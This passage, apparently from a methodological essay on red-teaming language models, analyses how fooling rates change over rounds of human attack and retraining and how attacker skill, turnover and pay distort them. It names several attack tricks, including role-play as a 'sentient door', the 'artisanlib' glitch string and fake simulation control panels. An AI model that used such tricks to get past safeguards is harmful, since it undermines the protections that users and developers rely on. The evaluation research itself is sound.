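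Suppose the filter fails on insults that mix two languages. The testers hit this region once in a million messages, but a community of bilingual users hits it once in a hundred. After 10,000 tests, the region is 99% likely to still be open. Its expected contribution to the failure rate is about one in a million on the testers' messages but nearly 1% on the bilingual users' messages, which is more than the 0.37% bound on all 100 regions together.

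If users hit every region at most ten times as often as the testers do, the bound for those users is ten times as high. Hired attackers look for failures on purpose, so they may hit every region more often than ordinary users do, in which case the original bound overstates the users' risk. But if there is a region that the testers never reach, no amount of further testing by them limits the harm it can do.

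Software testers know this problem well. In the experience of Brady and colleagues, a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, and another tester who then takes over often finds several important bugs quite quickly. They recommend that different people test at the same time rather than one after another. Bishop and Bloomfield compare using a program in a new way to running a separate, untested program. In their data on telephone exchanges, reliability sometimes dropped after years of use, apparently because companies were installing exchanges at new sites with different settings.

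A new attack style could have the same effect on a language model. Sending a model 10,000 single messages does not test it against documents with planted instructions. The bound is even less useful for judging worst-case reliability, because an attacker who has found one working message can send it repeatedly until the developer fixes the failure.

### From software faults to retrained models

Applying the theory requires a value for N, the number of failure regions, and nobody knows how to count them in a language model. Software engineers can estimate the number of faults from the length of the code, using the record of similar projects. There is no comparable list for a language model, either of its faults or of the inputs worth trying. After 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.37% with 100 regions but 37% with 10,000 regions, and with more than about 27,000 it exceeds 100% and is useless. Bishop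 and Bloomfield describe the extreme case of infinitely many infinitely small faults, in which testing and fixing leave the failure rate unchanged, which would be failure migration.

Retraining can do better than the theory allows, because it may weaken failures that nobody has found. The formula counts only the regions that testers hit, but a filter trained to recognise sarcasm from one set of examples might also catch related insults from a different region. The formula still applies when a model's answers vary by chance. If one message in 1,000 falls in a region and the model mishandles a tenth of those messages, the hit probability is 1 in 10,000. Developers usually retrain once per round, not after every break, but the formula still applies as long as the repairs are in place when they measure the failure rate.

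Incomplete repairs are manageable. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if a fault has to cause d failures before anyone fixes it, the bound becomes d times as high. If retraining closes a region only after four breaks from it, a filter's bound after 10,000 tests would be about 1.5% instead of 0.37%.

Interference between repairs is more serious, because the theory assumes that fixing one fault doesn't affect the others. That assumption is often false even in ordinary software. Cobb and Mills report that most of the failures Adams traced came from attempts to fix other failures. The US National Academies observe that reliability often doesn't improve steadily during development, because corrections sometimes add defects. Retraining could add defects at least as easily as a programmer's patch, since it changes many weights at once.

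Bishop and Bloomfield argue that a faulty correction makes little difference in the long run, because the new fault is tested too. But that testing starts only once the fault exists. If retraining creates one new region after 9,900 tests, that region has been through only 100 tests by the 10,000th. Its contribution is then at most 1/(e·100), or 0.37%, the same as the limit for all 100 original regions together.

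If every round of retraining opens new failure regions, the failure rate levels off above zero, as the number of failures did in the earlier example. Brady and colleagues derived the same pattern for living species, in which mutation keeps adding defects while natural selection removes them. A developer whose retraining opens one new region for every 1,000 tests will eventually face a failure rate of about one in 1,000, however long the loop runs. Running 10,000 tests between updates would lower that rate to about one in 10,000, if the larger updates opened no more regions than the smaller ones.

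## Fooling rates over successive rounds of human attack

Three research projects measured how often people fooled a model over several rounds of attack and retraining, and in all three the rate fell at first. Dinan and colleagues studied the detection of offensive messages, Nie and colleagues studied natural language inference, and Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) studied hate speech detection over four rounds in *Learning from the Worst*.

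| Attempts that fooled the model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive single messages | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% | |
| Natural language inference, confirmed errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | |
| Hate speech | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |

The projects counted attempts and checked errors differently, so the rows can't be compared with one another. All three date from 2019 or 2020 and used models far smaller than current ones. They are still useful records of what happens over repeated rounds of human attack and retraining, and in two of them the fooling rate levelled off well above zero.

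### Insults that stopped working

Dinan and colleagues scored each worker out of five. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

The workers' messages became harder for the original filter to catch, which suggests that weaker attacks don't explain the lower scores. That filter labeled the messages in every round, flagging 26% in round 1 and 17% in round 3. The newest filter flagged 81% of the same round 3 messages. Retraining had enabled the filter to catch many attacks that the original missed, although the comparison covers only the messages these workers sent.

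A filter can also stop more attacks by flagging more of everything, and the retrained filters did this to some extent. On a test of ordinary Wikipedia comments, F1 fell from 83.3 for the original filter to 81.3, 78.9 and finally 78.0. The last filter caught 86% of the offensive comments, up from 82% for the original, but the share of flags that were correct fell from 85% to 71%. For every 100 offensive comments, the original filter wrongly flagged about 14 harmless ones and the last filter about 35. Dinan and colleagues also trained a filter on the same number of offensive messages from workers who had no filter to beat. It scored 82.1 on the Wikipedia comments, so most of the loss came from training on successful attacks rather than from adding data.

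The successful attacks changed over the rounds. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the messages that workers wrote with no filter to beat, but in only 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% of the successful attacks in the three rounds. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the first group and in 5.8%, 5.5% and 9.8% of the successful attacks. Some workers used figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive. These percentages reflect both what the workers tried and what the filter missed. The rise in negation in round 3 could be a new tactic or an old weakness that retraining fixed more slowly than the others.

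In the next round, the workers had to reply within a conversation, and their average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89. In one chat, a speaker says they love to read, and the worker answers "reading the menu doesnt count", which is an insult only in context. The size of the increase is uncertain because two published figures conflict. The paper reports that 76.8% of messages fooled the model, which would produce an average score of about 4.7 with two tries per point, but a score of 2.89 implies about 35%. Even 35% is nearly twice the 18.3% of round 3.

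A filter that reads one message at a time can't detect that such a reply is an insult, however many single messages it trains on. Part of the fix was therefore to give the filter the earlier turns as well. After training on attacks from conversations, a filter that read those turns reached an F1 of 66.4 on held-out attacks of this kind, compared with 59.0 for one that saw only the last message.

### When the model changes between rounds

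In the inference project, Nie and colleagues gave each writer a passage and one of the three possible answers, then asked for a statement for which that answer was correct but the model would choose another. In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. It follows that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model answered that the passage neither supported nor contradicted this.

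| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before checking | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Confirmed errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Average tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Average seconds per confirmed error | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 |

The overall fooling rate rose slightly in round 3, when the researchers added passages from news, fiction, transcripts and how-to guides. It kept falling on Wikipedia passages, the source for the first two rounds. The average time writers needed per confirmed error stopped rising and fell from 355 seconds to 337, while the median stayed at about 189.

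The fall in the fooling rate from 18.33% to 8.07% coincided with a change of model. Writers in round 1 attacked BERT, a language model from 2018, and writers in later rounds attacked RoBERTa, a stronger successor. Before training on any breaks, RoBERTa answered 47.6% of the round 1 breaks correctly, compared with 44.2% for BERT after it had trained on breaks from that round. Switching models therefore helped about as much as retraining did. Both figures overstate the improvement because the test consisted entirely of examples the original BERT had got wrong.

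Raising the limit on tries after round 1 from five per passage to ten can also lower the fooling rate by itself. Suppose that writers fool the model on the first try for half of all passages and never for the other half. With a limit of five, one passage of each kind yields one success in six statements, a rate of 17%. With a limit of ten, it yields one in eleven, or 9%. Real passages don't divide so neatly, but a rate could halve in this way without any improvement in the model.

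A higher limit on attempts raises the fooling rate, rather than lowering it, when researchers count successes per target instead of per message. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), automated attackers tried to subvert AI agents running on Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. After one attempt, they had succeeded in 0.0%, 0.0% and 1.0% of trials. After fifteen attempts, the figures were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising when the trials ended. To interpret a fooling rate, readers need to know how many attempts the attackers had and whether the researchers counted successes per target or per message.

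The change of passages makes it hard to tell which weaknesses retraining fixed. In samples of 500 breaks per round, 38% in round 1 and 32% in round 2 relied on numbers, such as dates and ages. The share was much lower in round 3, though the paper gives two figures for it, 10% and 17%. The model may have become better with numbers, but the writers also had fewer to work with, since 73% of the sampled passages in round 2 contained numbers, compared with 42% in round 3.

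### Do old breaks help against new ones?

If each round of retraining fixes a whole type of failure, training on early rounds should help a model with later ones. Nie and colleagues tested this by training BERT on different combinations of rounds and scoring each version on the examples that had fooled models in each round. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Breaks in BERT's training data | Accuracy on round 1 breaks | Accuracy on round 2 breaks | Accuracy on round 3 breaks |
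|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

BERT is a fairer case here than RoBERTa because nobody attacked it after round 1, so the later tests are not collections of its own errors. Writers collected the round 3 breaks by fooling RoBERTa models trained on the first two rounds, which guaranteed that RoBERTa would score low on them after that training. It scored 20.4%, slightly less than the 22.1% it scored with no breaks in its training data, but this doesn't show that the two rounds of repair achieved nothing.

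The comparison could still understate how much retraining helped, because the RoBERTa models attacked in round 3 had learned from the same earlier breaks as the retrained BERT. If that training left both with the same weaknesses, the round 3 test would be harder on the retrained BERT than on the original.

Training on about 62,000 examples from rounds 1 and 2 raised BERT's accuracy on the round 3 breaks by 4.6 points, to roughly the level of guessing. Adding examples from round 3 raised it by another 12.7 points. The pattern was the same on the round 2 breaks, where training on round 1 raised accuracy by 3.7 points and adding round 2 examples raised it by another 12.6. New kinds of passage can't explain the round 2 result, because both rounds used Wikipedia. Each test had only 1,000 to 1,200 breaks, so a difference of three or four points could be chance, and the benefit from earlier rounds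 was small at best.

The later rounds also had more training data, with about 17,000 examples in round 1, 45,000 in round 2 and 100,000 in round 3, including many statements that had not fooled the model. Part of the jump in the last row could come from this extra data. Another part comes from training on other work by the same writers. The fully trained BERT scored 50.5% on the breaks from all three rounds together, but 46.3% on those from writers whose work was not in its training data.

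Later training did not undo earlier repairs. BERT's accuracy on the failures found in round 1 was 57.3% before it trained on round 3 and 57.2% afterwards, and its accuracy on two older inference tests fell by only about a point or less over the whole series. If this is failure migration, it seems to happen because the model starts with so many failures that each repair removes a small part of them, not because retraining creates new ones.

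The hate-speech project had more hopeful results. Vidgen and colleagues used the same RoBERTa design in every round, and their tests included entries that had not fooled the model, so selection affects the scores less. On the round 4 entries, the original model's average F1 score across hateful and harmless text was 60.9. Training on round 1 left the score unchanged, and adding round 2 raised it to 74.8. Adding round 3 raised it to 76.0, but this 1.2-point gain is about as large as the usual variation between training runs.

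Training on attacks from round 2 thus helped the model with entries written two rounds later. One likely reason is that the entries were of the same type. Half of the entries from round 2 onwards, but none in round 1, were small edits that made hateful text harmless or the reverse, for example by redirecting an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. The gain may come largely from learning to handle such edits, in which case it is weak evidence of improvement against other types of attack.

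Vidgen and colleagues also tested their models on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short cases, where accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. They warn that the test was not fully independent, because in round 2 they had given their annotators a list of known weaknesses in such models, and HateCheck tests for similar ones.

### Totals that hide which failures remain

In the hate-speech project, annotators could fool the model by writing hateful text that it passed or harmless text that it flagged. The overall fooling rate combines the two.

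| Entries that fooled the model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Hateful entries | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
| Harmless entries | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |

(The paper's text swaps the last two rows, but only this order is consistent with the overall rate in round 1.)

Between rounds 2 and 3, the overall fooling rate fell by 6.5 points, entirely because the model made fewer mistakes on harmless text. It missed a larger share of the hateful entries than before, so a platform concerned mainly with catching hate would have seen no progress after round 2.

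Part of the reason is that annotators wrote subtler attacks. Implicit abuse made up 15% of the hateful entries in round 2 and 29% in round 4, and the model missed between 40% and 54% of it in each round. But the miss rate also changed little for open insults against a group, the most common type of hate, going from 28.7% in round 2 to 29.2% in round 3 and 26.9% in round 4. The annotators were gaining experience throughout, so the model may have improved somewhat even though this rate stayed flat.

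The steep fall after round 1 is also hard to interpret. In round 1, the annotators saw the model's answer to every entry and could adjust their next attempt. From round 2 onwards, they wrote the edited half of the entries without feedback from the model. This change would probably have lowered the fooling rate even without retraining.

### Attacks on chatbots

Unlike a filter, which only labels text, a chatbot produces it, so an attacker has to draw out a bad reply. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers try to provoke offensive replies from ten chatbots over 5,784 conversations. The study had only one round of attack, but several of the bots were the same model behind different filters.

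With no filter, 29.4% of that model's replies were offensive. With a filter that Dinan and colleagues had built from their successful attacks, the share was 22.4%. A newer filter, trained on the same data but starting from a better language model, cut it to 9.9%. As in the inference project, the choice of model seems to have mattered at least as much as the attacks it trained on. Xu and colleagues caution against relying on these figures because their workers' skill and experience varied during collection.

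They then trained another filter on the new conversations and compared all of them on a fixed test of 180 conversations.

| Filter | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Earlier filter from Dinan and colleagues | 78.2% |
| Newer filter, same training data | 87.2% |
| Filter trained on the new conversations | 94.4% |

The last filter achieved this while making the bot change the subject in only 0.3% of replies in ordinary conversation, compared with 2.6% for the filter in the row above. But the test favoured this filter, because 30 of the 180 conversations came from attacks on the bot with the 87.2% filter and none came from attacks on the bot with the last filter. The same workers never had the chance to attack the last filter, so it is unknown how often they could have broken it.

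Meta had experts attack successive internal versions of *Llama 2* (2023), a family of chat models, over several months. It measured how many prompts per person per hour produced a violation of Meta's rules, rather than a fooling rate. For the version with 7 billion weights, that number fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

Meta also retested each candidate model on the prompts that had broken earlier ones. On average, the new model handled 90% of them safely. If the attackers' next prompts had been much like their old ones, the discovery rate would have fallen about tenfold in a single update, but it fell only fourfold over several updates. This suggests that retraining worked better on the prompts Meta already had than on those the attackers thought of next, although the attackers' growing skill could also explain the gap.

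### Comparing one round with the next

Some pairs of rates look like a series but come from different procedures. *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020) reports that a model which labels sentences as positive, negative or neutral was wrong on 47% of examples in round 1 and 19% in round 2. In round 1, the researchers took sentences from existing online reviews, choosing half of them because the model's label clashed with the reviewer's star rating. Workers tried to fool the model only in round 2, after it had been retrained.

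Potts and colleagues give further reasons for the lower rate. Some workers misunderstood the task and entered sentences that the model labeled correctly. Others wrote sentences with mixed feelings, which the model could not choose as a label. When the people checking the examples agreed that a sentence was mixed, the attempt did not count as a success, even though the model's label was wrong.

The project also showed that people search for failures narrowly. When workers wrote from scratch, dozens of their examples mentioned other people's opinion and then contradicted it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". A model that learned this pattern would look much harder to fool until the workers thought of another. The researchers then gave workers real review sentences to edit, which made the attacks more varied.

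The records of human attacks support only the narrow conclusion that people who attack a model in much the same way as before succeed less often after it is retrained. It is unclear how much of this is due to retraining, because other things changed at the same time. Over three rounds, Nie and colleagues changed the model, the passages, the limit on tries and the pay, which rose as the task became harder. Vidgen and colleagues kept the same model design but changed the writing task in every round, and ten of their twenty annotators joined only for the last four weeks.

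Testing every version of the attacker against every version of the model can separate these effects. *FORK* (2026) does this with automated attackers and a guard that protects an AI agent, each updated four times in turn. The attackers' average success rate was 51.0% against the original guard, 36.5% after the guard's first update and 32.7% after its second. It then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Since every guard faced the same attackers, changes in attack strength can't explain the early fall or the plateau. However, the test used only 65 cases, and the guard had trained on all of them, so the rates might be higher on new cases.

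Human attackers can't be stored and rerun this way because they remember what worked. Researchers can instead randomly assign some to attack the retrained model and others to attack an old version in the same week, with the same pay, instructions and limit on tries. This is called a frozen-model control, and none of the human series above included one.

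## How changing and learning attackers distort fooling rates

When the attackers or their rules change, the fooling rate can fall even if no repair worked, or stay level even if the repairs worked well.

### The fooling rate as a weighted average

Suppose attacker a makes a share w_a of all attempts and succeeds in a fraction s_a of them. The observed rate is then:

Fooling rate = Σ w_a · s_a(m, x_a, h_a)

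Here m is the version of the model, x_a is the attacker's experience, and h_a is the effort the attacker puts into each attempt. The weights are shares of attempts, not of people, so one person who writes a thousand messages counts as much as a hundred people who write ten each.

A model's fooling rate can fall because the mix of attackers changed, even if the model is no safer. If experts fool a model in 40% of their attempts and novices in 10%, and each group makes half the attempts, the fooling rate is 25%. If experts then make only a fifth of the attempts, the rate falls by more than a third, to 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%, although the model is unchanged and each group succeeds as often as before.

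A change in the mix of attackers can also hide a real gain. Suppose that retraining then stops a quarter of the successful attacks, so that experts succeed 30% of the time and novices 7.5%, while the experts' share of attempts goes back up from a fifth to a half. The fooling rate rises from 16% to 18.75%. With the old mix of attackers it would have fallen to 12%, so retraining lowered the rate by 4 points and the new mix raised it by 6.75.

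A developer who records who wrote each attempt can make this correction, but it accounts only for changes in the mix of attackers. If the experts get better between rounds, reweighting can't separate the effect of their improvement on their success rate from the effect of retraining.

### How unequal attackers are

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 US crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early chat models. About 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attacks. Because the attacks were so unevenly divided, the results are no more stable than those from about 80 equally active people. Some workers were also much better than others at drawing out harmful replies, even after a statistical adjustment for the models they faced. If a few of the busiest and best had left halfway through, the average success of the attacks could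 have dropped noticeably.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) suggest that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results of a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that averaging over everyone in an open contest may make attacks look weaker than they are, because many attempts come from beginners or from people who submit the same thing repeatedly.

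Some developers describe their attacker pool. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a test of Anthropic's filters, applicants rated themselves as newcomers, part-time hobbyists or full-time bug-bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting security flaws. Most of those invited had some experience. Such self-ratings are somewhat informative. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) cite a study of 92 people by Yu and colleagues in which those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to succeed more often. But the ratings in Anthropic's program cover the 405 people it invited, not all of whom took part, so the mix of experience among those who did may have been different.

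### Practice and borrowed tricks

Attackers' fooling rate rises with practice, which hides gains from retraining. The effect is clearest when the model doesn't change. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing 100 questions to fool a model that stayed the same throughout. When one of them worked alone, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from zero in the first session to 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three. Those figures come from only 43 questions, and in sessions with two people the share stayed between 57% and 62%. Still, if someone had retrained the model between the solo sessions, the rising rate would have made the retraining look ineffective.

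Attackers also learn from one another. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the winter of 2022–23, soon after ChatGPT came out. Many took ideas from prompts others had posted on Twitter, Reddit or Discord. A person can therefore come back for the next round more skilled without attacking anything in between.

Tricks spread fast in Tensor Trust, an online game. Each player writes instructions telling a language model to say "access granted" only to someone who enters a secret code, and other players try to get in without it. The paper *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) followed the attacks over nine weeks. At first most players asked or ordered the model to let them in. Later many told it to play a sentient door with a new code, and after that many inserted "artisanlib", a rare string that makes GPT-3.5 behave oddly. The underlying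 model stayed the same, though players kept rewriting their instructions. A developer who had retrained it during those weeks might have credited the retraining with the decline of each old trick.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, measured how often players copied attacks used against them, which the game shows them in full. Within a week, players had reused 10.0% of the attacks that beat their defence, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating at the time but never reached them. Most of the copying came from players who were already attacking heavily, so new tricks spread mainly to people who count heavily in the average fooling rate.

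| Where the attacker's text came from | Share of attacks | Share of successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker had received the same text before using it | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| Attacker had received a similar text | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Attacker was the first to use it | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Others had used it earlier, route unknown | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The overall success rate for these attacks was 6.3%. If texts that the attacker had received made up 20% of attacks instead of 8.9%, replacing new ones, and each kind kept its success rate, the overall rate would be about 7.6%, a fifth higher with no change in any defence. Received texts succeed more often partly because of selection, since people copy what has worked, but using more of them still raises the fooling rate.

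A model that joins a contest late faces attackers who have already practised on other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on a month-long contest with almost 2,000 participants, notes that OpenAI's o3 entered late, which may have inflated its measured failure rate. A newly retrained model faces the same problem if the same people keep attacking.

Attackers' learning doesn't always show up in the overall fooling rate. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, which had no repair stage, successes rose roughly in line with attempts on every model, so the fooling rate stayed about constant. On several models, successes rose faster for some stretches, perhaps because people found an effective trick and reused it. The organisers also added new tasks partway through, which could have offset some of the learning.

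### Boredom, drop-out and turnover

Tired attackers lower the rate and make a model look safer. Romero Diaz and colleagues admit that in their three-person sessions they were often tired of making so little progress, and sometimes submitted a question without fully debating it. Those sessions had the worst results, 50% and 33%, though disagreement within the group may also explain this. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked models out of curiosity or for fun, and spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Volunteers like these may spend much less time on the fifth version of a model than on the first.

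Drop-out can raise or lower the fooling rate, depending on who leaves. In the example where experts succeed 40% of the time and novices 10%, equal numbers of each give an overall rate of 25%. That rate falls to 20% if half the experts leave and rises to 30% if half the novices leave instead. Experts might leave for better-paid work, and novices because they keep failing. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest with 504 registrants, of whom 217 took part. About 98% of participants solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the last one. Some of the rest may have given up, and others may have tried and failed. A success rate for the late tasks that counted only people still trying would describe a more persistent group than the one that started.

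### Pay, limits and confirmation

The way attackers are rewarded can raise or lower the fooling rate. A bonus for each success encourages more care over each attempt, while a flat fee per task rewards speed. Bonuses also steer people towards particular targets. In HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest with more than 2,800 participants, the organisers doubled the score for beating ChatGPT and offered a separate $2,000 prize for the best attack on FlanT5, an open model. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, who describe the contest in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), had expected GPT-3, the default choice, to draw the most attempts. It drew about 56,000, against 277,000 for ChatGPT and 228,000 for FlanT5. If a developer moved a bonus like this to a harder target between rounds, the fooling rate across all targets would fall.

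The limit on tries affects the rate too, as in Nie and colleagues' project, but what counts as an attempt matters even more. HackAPrompt participants could test prompts in a practice area before submitting their best ones. The success rate was 7.7% in practice and 83.2% among submissions. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attacks but 12.8% of those submitted for judging. A project that began by counting submissions and later counted every try would report a large improvement.

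The fooling rate falls when the check on whether an attack succeeded is stricter. For Romero Diaz and colleagues' 100 questions, the platform's automatic scoring recorded 47 successes, whereas the annotators counted 55. The scoring compared the words in the two answers, so it accepted some replies that left out essential information. Ganguli and colleagues asked people to judge how successful a sample of attacks had been and found little agreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.55, depending on who the judges were and how finely they rated success.

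The choice of measure can determine whether a trend appears. Ganguli and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size in the attackers' own ratings. On an automatic harmlessness score, however, larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards preferred replies. But that training had rewarded high harmlessness scores, so the score was not an independent measure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automatic judges on identical outputs. The choice of judge and cutoff changed the success rate, and in one comparison it also changed which model looked more robust. The test covered only two models and two kinds of attack, but it shows why a developer should rescore every round's outputs with the same method before comparing rounds.

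Requiring a break to work twice would also affect fooling rates. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A project that added this requirement between rounds could lose up to half its confirmed breaks on such models.

### One trick, many successes

An attacker who finds a trick that works can reuse it with small changes. Each success counts towards the fooling rate, but all of them may come from the same failure region. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts in round 1. Sixty reuse a trick that always works, and 40 try new ideas, of which 8 succeed, so the fooling rate is 68%. The developer then retrains the model and blocks the trick. In round 2, all 100 attempts are new ideas, and 20 succeed. The fooling rate has dropped from 68% to 20%, but new ideas still work one time in five, so the retraining fixed one failure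 region and had no measurable effect on the rest.

Real attackers have good reasons to repeat themselves. Ganguli and colleagues paid most workers per set of five conversations, and some workers used a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, starting with a given letter. They could produce many attacks with little thought by changing the group and the letter. In Tensor Trust, leading players reused attacks on weakly defended accounts until the designers restricted what players could type, for example by banning vowels.

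Removing exact duplicates solves only part of the problem. Dziemian and colleagues did this, but still found 63 successful attacks that used nearly the same text, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel. One person had written all of them, and between them they worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and on 9 models. This attack had wide reach, so counting it once would understate the danger, while counting it 63 times overstates how much of the model's behaviour people had explored. A developer can report both the number of successes and the number of distinct tricks. (Automated attackers can also settle on a few tricks.)

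### Designs that remove the distortions

No single remedy deals with all these problems.

| Design | What it removes | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of attackers to model versions | Systematic differences in skill between groups | Chance differences when groups are small |
| Blinding, so attackers don't know which version they face | Changes in effort caused by expectations | Attackers may recognise a version from its replies |
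| Attacks on old and new versions in parallel | Changes in tactics, pay or rules between rounds | People who attack both may carry tricks across |
| Frozen-model control over several rounds | Changes in the attackers that affect both groups equally | Attackers may learn differently from the two models |
| Separate writers for the test set | Gains from learning particular writers' habits | The new writers may use the same well-known tricks |
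| Breaks per hour instead of per attempt | Changes in how many quick or careless tries people make | Skill, and repeated use of one trick |

Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which one they faced. Their main comparisons between models held up after they adjusted statistically for each worker's average success, the harmfulness of what the worker was trying to do, and the hiring platform. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names behind labels that differed for each participant, but let participants choose and switch models, so effort still varied from model to model.

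Random assignment requires enough attackers as well as enough attempts. Suppose a developer draws 20 attackers at random from a population that is half experts and half novices, with the success rates above, and each makes 50 attempts. The measured rate will fall within about 7 points of the true 25% in 95% of cases, and the error depends mostly on how many of the 20 are experts. If the developer treated the 1,000 attempts as independent, they would calculate a margin of only about 2.7 points.

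Wallace and colleagues and the research group Redwood Research both used some of these designs in controlled studies.

### Subtracting the attackers' own change

With a frozen-model control, a developer can estimate how much the rate would have changed without retraining, and subtract that:

Effect of retraining = change on the retrained model − change on the frozen model

In these invented examples, two random groups first attack the same model, and the developer then retrains it for only one of them.

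| What happens to the attackers | Retrained model | Frozen model | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| They improve with practice | 30% → 27% | 30% → 39% | −3 − 9 = −12 points |
| They lose interest | 30% → 18% | 30% → 20% | −12 − (−10) = −2 points |

Without the control, the first repair would look nearly useless and the second very effective. In fact the first achieved six times as much.

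The subtraction assumes that attackers would have changed by the same amount in both groups if retraining had made no difference, which may not hold. People facing the retrained model may get discouraged or find that what they learned about the old version no longer applies, while those facing the frozen model can keep using every trick that has worked. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from blocking known tricks. To learn whether repairs reach undiscovered failures, a developer can also compare the two groups on new tricks alone.

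Chen and colleagues made a similar subtraction with real data from Tensor Trust, where players repaired their defences mostly by rewriting their instructions, without retraining any model. They looked at players who changed their defence after an attack got through, and compared how later attacks with similar wording did against those players and against everyone else. In 218 cases with attacks both before and after the change, the success rate fell from 54% to 24% against players who had made the repair and from 30% to 28% against others. A more careful estimate from 203 cases put the extra fall against players who made the repair at 24.5 percentage points (95% interval 13.3 to 36.2).

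The players chose whether and when to repair, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised control. But chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall, because similar attacks kept succeeding 55% of the time against players who made no change. The extra fall was 47.4 points when the later attack used identical text, 37.8 for very close variants and 16.5 under the loosest definition of similar wording. Each definition covers somewhat different cases, but the pattern suggests that these repairs gave less protection as the wording moved further from the attack that prompted them.

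## Controlled comparisons of models before and after retraining

In three experiments, people attacked an old version of a model and a retrained version over the same period. The retrained version was harder to break in all three, and because the timing was the same, changes in pay, rules or popular tricks are unlikely to explain the difference. In two of the experiments, though, the researchers found no measurable improvement on inputs that didn't resemble the attacks.

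### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace and colleagues hired three groups of online workers to write statements about ten paragraphs from old books. A model's task was to decide whether each statement followed from its paragraph. The first group had no model to fool. The second tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout. The third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds, and all three worked at the same time of day. At least three other people checked each statement, and the researchers dropped statements when too many checkers disagreed about the answer.

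The fooling rate fell on the retrained model but stayed roughly level on the frozen one, apart from swings that Wallace and colleagues attribute to different workers taking part in different rounds. Practice or boredom should have affected both groups of workers, so retraining is the most likely cause of the drop. The researchers don't report assigning workers to groups at random, but each group had more than 100 people, so a large difference in skill is unlikely.

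The attacks on the retrained model also became harder. The workers attacking it wrote more complex sentences from round to round, while the other two groups' sentences hardly changed. One statement that fooled the model in round 20 was "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts". The reader has to infer this from a paragraph that mentions only that Michael Faraday's father was the third of ten children. The fooling rate fell despite statements like this one.

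For an independent test, three members of the team and five outside researchers wrote 1,000 statements about the same ten paragraphs without interacting with a model, and the team discarded 21 that people found ambiguous. It then trained copies of the starting model on each group's statements. For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements from the first group gave the best results. After that, their benefit levelled off and the attackers' statements gave better results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the retrained model scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%.

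Attacks on the frozen model also produced better training data than ordinary writing did, though not as good as attacks on the retrained model. Both differences were statistically significant, so attacking a model helped, and updating it between attacks helped further. Each attack cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary statement, but the benefit of ordinary statements had levelled off, so spending the money on more of them would probably not have closed the gap.

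The team also checked whether the data was useful only for the kind of model that people had attacked. They trained ALBERT, a different language model that none of the workers had faced, on each collection. Its accuracy on the experts' test rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with the ordinary statements, 84.6% with attacks on the frozen model and 85.8% with attacks on the retrained one. The collections ranked in the same order as before, but the margins were smaller. The best collection raised ALBERT's accuracy by 16.7 points, compared with 14 for ordinary statements about the same paragraphs.

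### What ten passages can show

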